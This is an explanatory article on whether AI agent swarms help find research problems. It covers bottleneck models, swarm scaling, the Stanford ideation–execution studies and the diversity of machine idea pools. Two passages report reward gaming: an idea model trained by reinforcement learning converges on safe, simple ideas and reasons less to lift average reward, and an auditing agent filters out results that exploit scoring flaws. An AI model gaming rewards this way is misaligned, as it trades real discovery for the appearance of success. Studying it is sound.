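# AI agent swarms, the search for research problems, and the bottlenecks that remain after ideation

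## What it means to search for research problems with many AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, so that it can carry out many steps by itself. For example, it can read a paper, write code, run an experiment and use the result to choose what to try next. A swarm is a group of AI agents working in parallel, on one problem or on many, whether or not they communicate. Swarms are now an ordinary commercial product. According to *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), a test by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, OpenAI and Anthropic both offer systems in which a lead agent starts other agents, gives each a part of the task and combines their results.

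In most uses of AI agents, a person sets the task. In a more ambitious use, the agents find the research problem themselves. They read across a field, propose questions that nobody has asked, and work out which ones are worth attempting. Because agents are easy to copy, a swarm could in principle consider far more problems than people can. How much this would help research depends on what limits research now, and people disagree about that.

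### The stages of research

A piece of research passes through roughly six stages:

- Choosing a question: deciding which problem deserves effort at all.
- Ideation: producing candidate research questions, hypotheses or methods, before anyone tries one. The whole set of ideas that a person, model or swarm produces is its idea pool.
- Screening: sorting the candidates cheaply, on paper, and dropping most of them.
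- Execution: carrying an idea out, with all the experiments, proofs, data work and writing that this takes.
- Verification: establishing that the result is correct, by proof checker, computation, laboratory test or expert review.
- Acceptance: other researchers read the result, believe it and build on it.

The order is loose, since a failed experiment often sends people back to the question. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field up to June 2026, divides the process differently, into eight stages that run from idea generation through experiments and peer review to making posters and videos. Its first stage includes generating, refining and evaluating hypotheses. It is better to separate these tasks here, because a system might be very good at producing hypotheses but very bad at telling which to drop.

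AI already does some work at every stage of research, and does it quickly. In their survey, Kong and colleagues report that one system, The AI Scientist, wrote complete papers for about $15 each, and that another, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours. Neither figure is evidence that the papers were worth reading. They conclude that AI does well when a task is structured and something outside the model can check the answer, but much less well at new ideas, research-level experiments and scientific judgement.

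### Two claims, and some rivals

The first claim is about breadth, the number and variety of problems or approaches examined. Human researchers are few, each knows a small area, and each can try only a handful of ideas in a year, so they presumably miss good problems. Many agents working at once could examine a much wider range of problems and would find some of those that people missed.

The second claim is that ideas were never scarce in research. On this view, research lacks deep commitment, meaning sustained effort on one problem through failure, which ties up time, money and reputation. Most researchers have more ideas than they will ever pursue, and few will spend six years on one of them while their colleagues publish. The mathematician Terence Tao draws a related contrast between breadth and depth. If this is right, a swarm that produces ten thousand more ideas only adds to a surplus,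 but the claim that commitment is the scarce input needs its own evidence.

The two claims are compatible as stated, because a swarm could examine a vastly larger space and still make little difference to what gets discovered. Someone could also agree that ideas are plentiful but dispute the second claim, arguing that something other than commitment is scarce.

One possible bottleneck is research judgement, often called research taste, which is the ability to tell in advance which questions or experiments are worth pursuing. A language model can produce a thousand proposals on climate change overnight, but if only five are good, the hard part is identifying them. Another possible bottleneck is execution, especially when it requires a laboratory. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes Google DeepMind researchers who expect plausible ideas to be plentiful and the progress of AI scientists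 to be "bottlenecked primarily by physical resources and empirical validation". The same newsletter describes SciUniverse, a test in which AI models operate a mostly automated laboratory; the best model passed 45.3% of the tasks. A third possible bottleneck is verification. Kong and colleagues find that, at many stages of research, AI can produce plausible output faster than it can show that the output is correct.

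Each of these bottlenecks would have different symptoms. If judgement is scarce, effort would be wasted on poor questions. If execution is scarce, good proposals would pile up untried, and if verification is scarce, results would pile up unchecked. If commitment is scarce, many problems would be started and yield first results, but few would be pursued to the end.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

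A bottleneck is the stage whose capacity limits total output, so speeding up other stages adds little. Suppose a research group spends 5% of its time on ideation, and a swarm then reduces that time to zero. Each project now takes 95% of the time it used to, so the group finishes at most 1/0.95 times as many projects, a gain of about 5%. In general, eliminating a stage that takes a share s of the time multiplies output by 1/(1 − s), so doubling output this way requires eliminating a stage that takes half the time. The 5% is an assumption, and the true share must vary considerably between fields, but few scientists would put it near half.

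Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, reports that OpenAI came to use 124 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) per researcher while running only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. Naam treats this as a case of steep diminishing returns. The figures would also fit a situation where machine thinking had become abundant and something else, perhaps chips or staff attention, limited the number of experiments. The comparison is crude, since the experiments may have grown larger or better.

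The economist Benjamin Jones has a more general version. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a large set of complementary tasks, each of which either people or machines perform. Write r for the output at one task. The rate of progress is then proportional to

(average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ), with θ < 0.

The parameter θ measures how strong the bottlenecks are. When θ is very negative, the weakest task alone determines the rate of progress. When θ is closer to zero, more output on one task partly makes up for less on another. Progress also depends on the share of tasks that machines can do and how well they do them.

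Now let machines take over a share γ of the tasks, starting level with people on cost, and become unboundedly good at them. Jones's formula for the growth rate then implies a ceiling on the speed-up of

(1/(1 − γ))^(1 + 1/|θ|).

With extremely strong bottlenecks, the exponent is 1 and free ideation at 5% of the tasks gives a 5% gain, as in the simple arithmetic. With θ = −1, the exponent is 2 and the gain is about 11%. The "at most 5%" above therefore assumes that each finished project needs a fixed amount of each stage. The limit is higher if abundant ideas can partly substitute for other work, but not much higher at moderate values of θ. The ceiling depends much more on γ, the share of tasks that machines do. If machines do half the tasks, the ceilings for exponents 1 and 2 are 2 and 4, and if they do nine tenths, the ceilings are 10 and 100.

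Jones also derives that a 1% gain in machine productivity speeds up progress by 1% times the machines' share of research spending. If machines account for 5% of spending, making them 10% more productive speeds up progress by about 0.5%. The return falls as machines improve, because spending shifts to the tasks that still need people.

The model assumes that ideation is a twentieth of research and that AI will stay confined to it. Either assumption could be wrong, and systems like FARS also run experiments and write papers. The model is useful for showing that anyone who expects a large effect from a swarm of idea-producing agents has to believe that ideation takes up much more of research than it seems to, that the bottlenecks are weak, or that the agents will take over most of the other stages too.

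### More candidates, and a better best one

A good objection to this arithmetic is that it only counts projects, which differ enormously in value. A group that completes only 5% more projects might still do far better science if it picks each one from a thousand candidates instead of ten. Ideation would then help mainly by improving the best idea available, and very little by saving time.

Suppose the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The best of 10 independent ideas is then on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. More ideas therefore improve the best one, but slowly. Going from 10 ideas to 1,000 roughly doubles how far the best one is above the mean.

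But somebody has to recognise the best idea before trying it. Suppose a model or a panel of experts gives each candidate a screening score that has correlation ρ with its true quality. If the group picks the candidate with the top score, the expected true quality of its pick is ρ times the expected top score. The table gives the results for perfect screening and for two imperfect kinds.

| Independent ideas | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.3 |
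|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 0.97 |

If screening scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the true quality of ideas, going from ten ideas to a thousand raises the expected quality of the top-scoring idea from about 0.5 to about 1.0 standard deviations above the mean. Raising the correlation to 0.6 achieves nearly the same with only ten ideas. This is the simplest argument that research judgement is the scarce input.

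In the weak-screening column, the top-scoring idea among a thousand has a score 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, but its true quality is only 0.97 standard deviations above. Its rating will therefore drop a lot between the start and end of the work, even if nobody made a mistake in the lab. Researchers call this drop the ideation–execution gap. Selection on a noisy score can produce it, and so can poor implementation.

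The result also depends on how many ideas the group can carry out. Suppose execution reveals an idea's true quality exactly. If the group skips screening, carries out ten random ideas and keeps the best, it gets 1.54, which beats screening a thousand ideas at ρ = 0.3 and trying only the winner. If it instead uses the same weak scores to shortlist ten of the thousand and carries out those ten, the best comes out at about 2.3. A larger pool therefore helps even when screening is poor, but most of its value is lost if the group can try only one idea.

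Two of the assumptions are questionable. The first is that the ideas are independent. Language models repeat themselves a good deal when asked for thousands of ideas, and a thousand proposals with only 50 distinct ideas among them are worth no more than 50. The best would be about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, or about 0.67 after the weak screening. The second assumption is that the value of research follows a normal distribution. It probably has a much heavier tail, with a few questions worth more than all the rest together. Under a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, a common heavy-tailed distribution, generating a hundred times as many ideas makes the best one ten times as valuable, whereas under the normal distribution its value only doubled. This is the best argument for breadth, but it also makes screening more important, because missing the one great question would lose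 much more value.

### What a larger swarm buys

So far the number of ideas has served as a proxy for the size of the swarm. The philosopher Toby Ord has analysed swarm size directly, treating a swarm as one more way of spending computation while a model works on a task. His central finding, as summarised and quoted by Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is that effective effort grows as the number of agents raised to a power λ, where λ is less than 1. Economists use the same parameter, called "stepping on toes", for human research, where each additional researcher adds less because people get in one another's way. Ten times as many agents, each working as long as before, have the same effect as giving a single agent 10^λ times the tokens. Ord puts this multiple at 3 to 5, which corresponds to a λ between about 0.5 and 0.7.

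In Ord's example, four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total to match the performance of one agent working alone. Each used about half as many tokens as the lone agent, so running them at the same time could in theory halve the time the job takes. The implied λ is 0.5, because four agents have 4^0.5 = 2 times the effect of one. Extending the same formula to 10,000 agents gives an effect equal to between 100 and 630 times the effort of one, but it is very uncertain whether the formula holds at that scale.

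Ord concludes that swarms are mainly for people in a hurry. Other evidence points roughly the same way. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues find in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that letting an agent work longer in sequence scales differently from running attempts in parallel. Vals AI ran GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding benchmark, alone and in teams, at two levels of reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as a single agent, and the difference in scores was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons, Sol at medium effort. Swarms do have practical advantages. Epoch AI, a research institute, points out that an agent doing five independent subtasks in sequence still has the first four in its working memory when it reaches the fifth, which is more wasteful than splitting them among several agents.

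It is less clear how pessimistic this should make anyone. Naam holds that parallel agents mostly increase speed, and that their gains on harder problems fade quickly and may stop altogether. Ord also assumes broadly diminishing returns, but he had hoped λ would be lower, because a low value would make it less likely that AI research done by AI leads to explosive feedback.

All of these measurements concern performance on tasks that somebody had already set, so they don't directly measure how well agents find problems. Adding agents could help more or less with finding problems than with those tasks. Proposing questions looks ideal for a swarm because one candidate need not wait for another, which suggests a λ nearer to 1. But a thousand agents with the same training and the same instruction to find something interesting may well all propose similar problems, whereas a coding team that divides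 up a program at least knows who is responsible for each part.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why duplication hurts research in particular. A second factory making the same robots doubles the supply of robots, but a second team writing the same paper adds almost nothing, because anyone can already use the first team's result. Extra researchers help only as far as someone can divide the work into different useful pieces and combine the results. Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, calls the means of doing this parallelization technology and argues that standard growth models leave it out. In Trammell's model, effective research input is whichever is scarcer, the supply of researchers or parallelization technology. Once the technology is scarcer, more agents add nothing until it improves.

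Copies of one AI model are easy to brief and can share code and logs immediately, which should greatly raise the number that can usefully work together. But they also think alike, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr. A search across many possible problems has the same difficulty when only 50 of a thousand ideas are distinct.

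Another limit is what Trammell calls serial depth, meaning that some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, however many agents are available. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates a research task as a network of about 723 steps in 17 layers, where each step varies or combines earlier ones and can start only when they are finished. Later steps take up to ten times as long as the first. With these settings, the longest chain of dependent steps takes about 94 units of time and the whole network would take one agent about 3,000, so a swarm of any size could finish at most about thirty times as fast as one agent.

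Chai also measures a swarm's coverage, the share of steps it finishes, separately from the best score among those steps, and the two can diverge. Chai fitted the simulation to records of two real searches for better ways to train AI models, where the best recipes lay 94% and 92% of the way down the network. A swarm that thoroughly covered only the upper half of either network would have tried many things and missed the best one. These are only two searches, both in machine learning and both aimed at improving a known quantity. Still, they suggest that good results may lie at the end of long chains of earlier results, which would be a reason to search deeply that does not depend on human psychology or careers.

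Coordination is the part of searching with many agents most likely to change soon. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* is the coding-tool company Cursor's account of its own work. It describes an early swarm that built a web browser from scratch, though well short of polished software, and the company's later effort to engineer swarms deliberately. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says he had expected that people would have to organise agents much as they design a company, but now thinks that AI can learn to organise the work itself. How much agents gain by interacting may depend on the goal, though. *SwarmWorld* (Downes, 2026) quotes an experiment by Subhadeep Pal, Fiona Wang and Markus Buehler with societies of agents in a shared world. Interaction helped most when success meant "building and maintaining a technological ecology", and less when the aim was to find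 a single record-setting object. Searching for the one best research question looks more like the second aim, so interaction may help it less.

Trammell proposes directly measuring how many agents can work on a problem before extra ones mostly duplicate one another. Increasingly large groups of agents would get the same well-defined research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same amount of time. This test would be harder to run on the search for problems, because training efficiency can be measured within hours, while the value of a research question may take years to become clear.

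## Machine ideas and human ideas before and after they were carried out

A Stanford University group ran two linked experiments on the quality of machine-generated research ideas. In 2024 it asked experts to compare written ideas from a language model with written ideas from human researchers. In 2025 it reported what happened when other researchers spent about a hundred hours each turning some of those ideas into finished projects. The machine ideas scored higher than the human ideas before anyone tried them, but lost that lead afterwards. Both experiments used ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024 that is now several generations old, so the scores apply to that model and not to the models of late 2026.

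### Ideas on paper

For the first experiment, described in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) through social media, Slack channels and a conference. Forty-nine people wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas. These groups included 24 people who did both, but nobody reviewed their own idea. Writers had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. They earned $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best ideas.

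All the ideas were about prompting, which means changing a language model's instructions to get better answers. The group chose prompting because it needs little computing power, so other people could carry the ideas out later. Each writer picked one of seven topics, such as coding, safety or factual accuracy, and the AI agent then produced an idea on the same topic, because reviewers might otherwise have compared exciting topics with dull ones. Humans and agent filled in the same template, from problem statement to fallback plan, and a language model rewrote every proposal in one style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten human and AI proposals apart were right half the time, no better than chance.

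The agent searched Semantic Scholar, an academic database, for up to 120 papers on the topic and scored them for relevance. It then wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic. Each prompt contained ten of the higher-scoring papers, some example ideas, and the titles of the agent's earlier ideas with an instruction not to repeat them. A program removed near-duplicates, and the agent expanded the remaining ideas into full proposals. It then ranked the proposals in a five-round tournament, pairing those with similar scores and giving the better one in each pair a point.

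Reviewers scored three groups of 49 ideas each without knowing their source: the human ideas, the agent's top-ranked ideas, and ideas that Si picked by hand from the agent's output. Only 17 ideas appeared in both AI groups. In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the human ideas (p < 0.05).

| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by the agent | AI ideas, picked by Si |
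|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64* | 5.81* |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19* | 5.46* |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34* |

These tests treat each review as a separate observation, although several reviews concern the same idea. When Si and colleagues counted each idea once, the novelty advantage remained statistically significant for both AI groups. The excitement advantage remained significant only for the ideas Si had picked, and the overall advantage narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The secure finding is therefore the novelty advantage, which is a little under one point on a ten-point scale.

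Thirty-seven of the 49 human writers thought of their ideas on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their ideas in the top 43% of those they had worked on. So the experiment compared the winners of a large contest among machine ideas with roughly median human ideas.

Novelty is also hard to score without knowing all the earlier work. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 50 AI-written research documents to 13 experts and told them to assume copying and look for the source. Thirty-six were new proposals from the Stanford code, four were examples that the Stanford group had released, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist. The experts found that 24% either matched an existing method step by step or borrowed a large part of it without credit, and the researchers whose work had been copied confirmed these cases. They included two of the four Stanford examples.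 The agent's own check for copying removed only about 1% of proposals. Gupta and Pruthi did not put human proposals through the same search, so nobody knows whether the human rate would be lower.

### Four thousand ideas, two hundred of them distinct

Of the 4,000 ideas the agent wrote on each topic, only about 200 were distinct. To count them, a program converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning and discarded any idea whose similarity to an earlier one exceeded 0.8, where 1 means identical. The share of new ideas in each batch kept falling, and the total number of distinct ideas levelled off. The count depends on the cut-off, which the group chose after looking at examples.

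To save money, Gupta and Pruthi ran the same code with 500 ideas per topic instead of 4,000, and got 138 distinct ones. By comparison, the additional 3,500 ideas in the Stanford run yielded about 62 more distinct ideas, or one for every 56 attempts. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 4,000 independent ideas is about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 2.7 for the best of 200. Newer models may repeat themselves less, but *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) draws the conclusion in its title from an analysis of 219,655 ideas from later systems.

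The agent was no better at finding the best of its 200 ideas. Si and colleagues asked several AI judges to distinguish the ideas that human reviewers had placed in the top quarter from those in the bottom quarter. The best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet comparing ideas in pairs, was right 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o scored 45% or 50% depending on the method, and the reviewer built for The AI Scientist scored 43.3%.

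But the experts hardly agreed with one another either. When the group split each idea's reviewers into two halves, one half matched the other's sorting only 56.1% of the time. By the same measure, reviewers at two large AI conferences, who had finished papers to read, agreed 66% and 71.9% of the time. An AI judge can't agree closely with experts who disagree among themselves, so the AI judges' low scores are weak evidence about the judges and stronger evidence that research ideas are hard to assess on paper.

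### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports on 43 of these ideas, 19 human and 24 AI, after experienced researchers had carried them out. Each researcher named some preferred topics and then received a random idea from one of them, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They had three months and spent 103 hours on average. Each delivered working code and a short paper. A group of 58 expert reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas, wrote four or five reviews per project.

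The researchers could change experimental details such as datasets, but not the proposed method. They made about three changes per idea in both groups. Reviewers also scored how faithfully each project followed its original idea and how good the code was, and the two groups scored almost the same on both. Poorer execution of the AI ideas is therefore unlikely to explain the change in their scores.

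| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas: before → after | Change | AI ideas: before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas fell significantly further than the human ideas on all four measures. This is the ideation–execution gap.

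The human ideas finished ahead on every measure, but none of the final differences is statistically significant when each project is counted once. Both groups did poorly. Their average overall scores were below 4, and a 4 on the review form means rejection at a major AI conference.

### What reviewers saw the second time

Reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether the method will work, and many assumed that it would. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Once the ideas had been carried out, nearly all reviewers discussed the results. One complained that another AI idea, for making chatbots more empathetic, was hardly better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, unsuitable measures of success and heavy computing requirements, which reviews of proposals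 had rarely mentioned.

Some of the AI proposals were too ambitious to carry out in three months. In six of them, and in none of the human ones, the researchers replaced evaluation by human participants with automatic scoring. One of the six had impressed reviewers with its plan to have native speakers judge the model's answers. After the change, a reviewer listed the lack of manual evaluation as a weakness. These replacements explain little of the gap, though, because the result barely changed when Si and colleagues excluded the six ideas.

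The fall in novelty is more puzzling, since running an experiment doesn't change whether somebody had the idea before. Reviewers of the finished projects spent longer on each review (about 53 minutes, compared with 32) and had a fuller account of the method, so they may have recognised more earlier work. That would fit the hidden copying that Gupta and Pruthi found.

Selection probably contributed as well. An AI ranker had chosen the AI ideas from about 200 per topic based on how they read, while most human writers submitted an idea they had just thought of. If the ranker and the human reviewers favored the same surface features, this selection would have raised the AI ideas' first scores more than their real quality. Human ideas chosen the same way would probably show a gap too.

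### How much weight the gap can bear

The sample is small, and there is some luck in it. The 24 AI ideas that people carried out had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for the two full sets of AI ideas. The 19 human ideas had averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for their full set. High scores that are partly luck tend to fall on a second measurement. If the full-set averages are used as the starting point, the AI ideas would have lost about 1.4 points on effectiveness and the human ideas about 0.3. The difference between the two losses shrinks from 1.8 points to about 1.1, which is still substantial.

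Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish, nearly all for personal reasons. If people were more likely to drop weak ideas, the finished projects would look better than the full set. The people working on AI ideas knew their topics a little better but spent 19 fewer hours working, and it is hard to say in which direction these differences biased the result.

The rule against changing the method is a more basic limitation of the experiment. It was necessary because otherwise the experiment would have measured the researchers' ability to rescue ideas. But in ordinary research, people drop a part that fails, notice something odd in the data and end up with a different project. An AI proposal could fail as written and still be a good place to start, and this design can't detect that.

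The study was also narrow in scope, since all the projects were about prompting and the ideas had to be feasible within three months. Researchers can quickly test whether a prompting method improves a score. The results provide little evidence about questions that need years of work, a laboratory or a new theory, and Si and colleagues warn against extending them to other kinds of research.

Results with newer models are mixed. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), reviewers compared proposals from newer models with papers from 2026, without being told which were which. They rated the proposals furthest behind on expected success and closest on presentation. This pattern would be expected if the ideation–execution gap persisted, but the comparison favors the papers, which describe ideas that somebody has already made work. The reviewers also flagged 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, against 39% of the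 papers, so they were less blind than the Stanford reviewers. By contrast, Anthropic reported in 2026 that its agents' ideas had beaten those of human researchers.

### Can anyone tell in advance?

For a swarm, the most important numbers in the execution study may be the correlations between an idea's scores before and after it was carried out. For the overall score, the correlation was −0.09 among AI ideas and 0.16 among human ideas. For excitement, the correlation among AI ideas was −0.32, so the AI ideas that reviewers found more exciting on paper tended to be rated less exciting after they were carried out.

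With only 24 ideas, however, a measured correlation of −0.09 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.3. The final scores are also noisy, and all the AI ideas had already survived one selection, which hides part of any relationship that exists. The data make a true correlation near 0.6, the value for the stronger of the two imperfect kinds of screening considered earlier, unlikely, but they don't prove that expert screening is useless.

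*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) addressed a narrower question, which of two ideas will score better on a benchmark (a standard test). Five experts judged each of 45 pairs of NLP ideas, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, and that could search older papers, was right on 64.4% of the same pairs and 77% of a larger set. Models without that training did no better than chance.

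Wen and colleagues also tested their system on 33 cases from the Stanford execution study, asking it to predict whether a new idea would beat an existing method. It got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found that training also works on a much smaller model. Theirs, with 8 billion parameters, picked the better idea 77.1% of the time, against 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. If true quality and predicted quality both follow normal distributions, a judge who picks the better of two random ideas with probability p has a correlation with true quality of

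sin(π(p − 1/2)).

An accuracy of 61% then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34, and 77% to about 0.75. A correlation of 0.75 would be a very large improvement in screening, but that estimate is too high. Mule and colleagues built their test from pairs with clearly different results, which makes the choice easier than it would be between random ideas. Their ideas also came from published leaderboards, so each had already worked well enough for someone to report it. And the models learned to predict benchmark scores, which are only part of what makes research worth doing.

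Judging novelty may be a different problem from judging success. *HindSight* (2026) tests 200 machine ideas on ten AI topics by checking how well they match papers that appeared later. The ideas that an AI judge rated as more novel tended to match worse. The judge may have been rewarding novel-sounding language. But the test also favours ideas close to what people went on to publish, so a truly original idea would do badly too. The study used only one AI judge, and its result can't distinguish between these explanations.

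### Feeding the results back

If nobody can reliably tell which ideas will work before trying them, another option is to try far more ideas and let the results guide the next ones. This requires carrying out each idea with little time and money. In 2024 the Stanford group had built an agent to carry out ideas automatically, but its results were misleading because it often skipped or altered steps of the proposed method.

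In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a program that takes hundreds of ideas written in ordinary English, has a model turn each one into code, and runs the experiments in parallel. They tested it on two problems: training a small language model to a set level of accuracy in less time, and improving a method for training a model to solve mathematics problems. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 implemented their own ideas for the first problem, more than 90% ran and produced a result.

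In the first set of experiments, a model proposed 50 or 80 ideas per round, received their results, and proposed more. Some new ideas combined earlier successes, while others had to differ from all previous ideas. Within ten rounds, this search raised accuracy on the mathematics problem from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same task. It cut training time on the other problem from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the best human entry on a public leaderboard took 2.1 minutes.

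GPT-5 found better ideas when it used results from earlier rounds than when it generated the same number of ideas (up to 240) without them. But GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 soon stopped improving, and only Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on. The winning mathematics result came in an early round, when Sonnet 4.5 found that a simpler training formula worked better and then tuned its settings. Si and colleagues did not test whether any of the winning ideas would work on larger models or other data.

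The second set of experiments used the results to train the model that produces the ideas, Qwen3-30B, by reinforcement learning. The model received a higher reward when an idea performed better, and training made ideas of that kind more likely. The average reward rose, from 0.25 to 0.34 on the mathematics problem, but the best idea in each round did not improve. On the other problem, versions of just two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 of the 128 by the end.

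An idea that fails to run gets zero reward, so the safest way to raise the average is to propose something simple that always runs. Ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, so the model learned to reason less. The average is the wrong thing to reward for discovery, because one excellent idea is worth more than a hundred safe ones. The model in the 2024 study produced duplicate ideas without any training on results, and training of this kind made repetition worse.

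The remedy is less obvious. The reward may be at fault, in which case training should favour the best idea in a batch over the average. Or the program carrying out the ideas may be too weak, so that ambitious ideas fail for reasons unrelated to their merit. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) gave these findings to two models and asked each to choose the next research direction. Opus 4.5 chose to change the training, and GPT-OSS 120B chose to improve execution. The test counts only improving execution as correct, because it matches the direction attributed to the original researchers. But Si and colleagues list both problems among their limitations, so accepting only one answer looks rather arbitrary.

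Better execution also requires checking that the code tests the intended idea, because a program can score well while testing something else. *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Google Cloud that uses an auditing agent for this. The agent compares the code with the idea, throws out results that exploit flaws in the scoring, and rewrites the idea's description if the code did something else. The system also groups similar ideas and decides which groups get more experiments. On ten engineering tasks, such as speeding up a sorting program, it beat the strongest earlier system by 1.6 percentage points on one group and 4.9 on the other. It also reached that system's best score up to 3.1 times as fast.

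Choi and colleagues assume that proposing an idea takes few resources compared with implementing and testing it. In their mathematical analysis, exploring more directions helps most when many look plausible but only a few are good.

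## Whether pools of machine ideas cover more ground than human papers

Exploring more directions only helps if the directions differ. A swarm could produce a thousand proposals that all look new but cover little ground because they resemble one another. Reviewers judge an idea's novelty by comparing it with earlier work, but judging the breadth of a pool requires comparing its ideas with one another.

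Suppose a hundred hospitals each ask the same model for a new way to reduce infections, and each receives a plan to combine ward sensors with a forecasting program. If nobody has published such a plan, a reviewer at each hospital could fairly rate it as novel, even though the hospitals have only one idea between them.

The same point has a simple geometric form. An embedding, the kind of list of numbers that the Stanford group used to find duplicate ideas, works like a position in space, with similar texts close together. Let c be the centre of the existing literature, and let each machine idea lie at c + d + e. Here d is a shift that all the machine ideas share, and e is the part peculiar to one idea, which averages to zero over the pool. If σ² is the average squared length of e, then

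average squared distance from the centre of the literature = |d|² + σ²

average squared distance between two ideas = 2σ².

A large shared shift makes every idea look novel and adds nothing to breadth.

Developers of research agents often don't even check whether individual ideas are new. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 working systems and found that only 38% came with any account of how the developers had checked novelty.

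### Ideas and papers from the same starting literature

The largest comparison of pools of machine ideas with human papers is *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, by Yixuan Tang and Yi Yang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. It covers 155 research areas in 12 fields, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power. Tang and Yang defined the areas by grouping papers that cite the same earlier work. They then gave AI agents the titles and abstracts of sets of five related papers from each area, all from 2020 to 2025.

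They tested five agent designs. The simplest was a single prompt, and the other four were the idea-generating parts of The AI Scientist, ResearchAgent, Agent Laboratory and Co-Scientist. These four use different methods: revising an idea over several rounds, developing it in stages, having agents discuss it, or running a tournament between rival hypotheses. All four could search for more papers, but only those that existed at the time. The instructions for every design called for novelty, and Agent Laboratory's required something "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

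| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the centre of the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most frequent keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

Both distances are cosine distances between text embeddings. A distance of 0 means the embeddings point in the same direction. The human papers in the first row are the starting papers, and those in the other rows are later papers that cite at least one starting paper. AI ideas have no citations, so Tang and Yang gave each one the average score of the 20 human papers closest to it.

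The 7.5% gap in the first row could reflect heavy repetition, because repeating ideas can lower the average distance only slightly. Each area had about 1,400 machine ideas. If these were 13 distinct ideas, each repeated about a hundred times, and the 13 were as far apart as human papers are, two ideas picked at random would be copies one time in 13. The average distance would then be 0.599 × 12/13 = 0.553, almost exactly what Tang and Yang measured. The average would be the same if all 1,400 ideas were different but slightly closer together than human papers are. The result shows that the machine pools are more concentrated, but not how many different ideas they contain.

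Mixing ideas from different agent designs or models did little to broaden the pool. The average distance was 0.572 between ideas from different designs and 0.570 between ideas from different models, both still below the human figure. Mathematics was the only one of the 12 fields in which the machine ideas were not more concentrated than the human papers.

The starting papers account for some of the gap. An agent that has to build on five papers will tend to produce ideas somewhere between them, and averages of five papers vary less than single papers do. The second row has a similar problem, because a human paper had to cite only one of the five, perhaps in passing, while the agents had to work from all of them. Searching for more papers seems to move ideas further from the starting ones. The single prompt, which had no search, stayed closest to the starting papers at 0.265, while Agent Laboratory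 reached 0.382.

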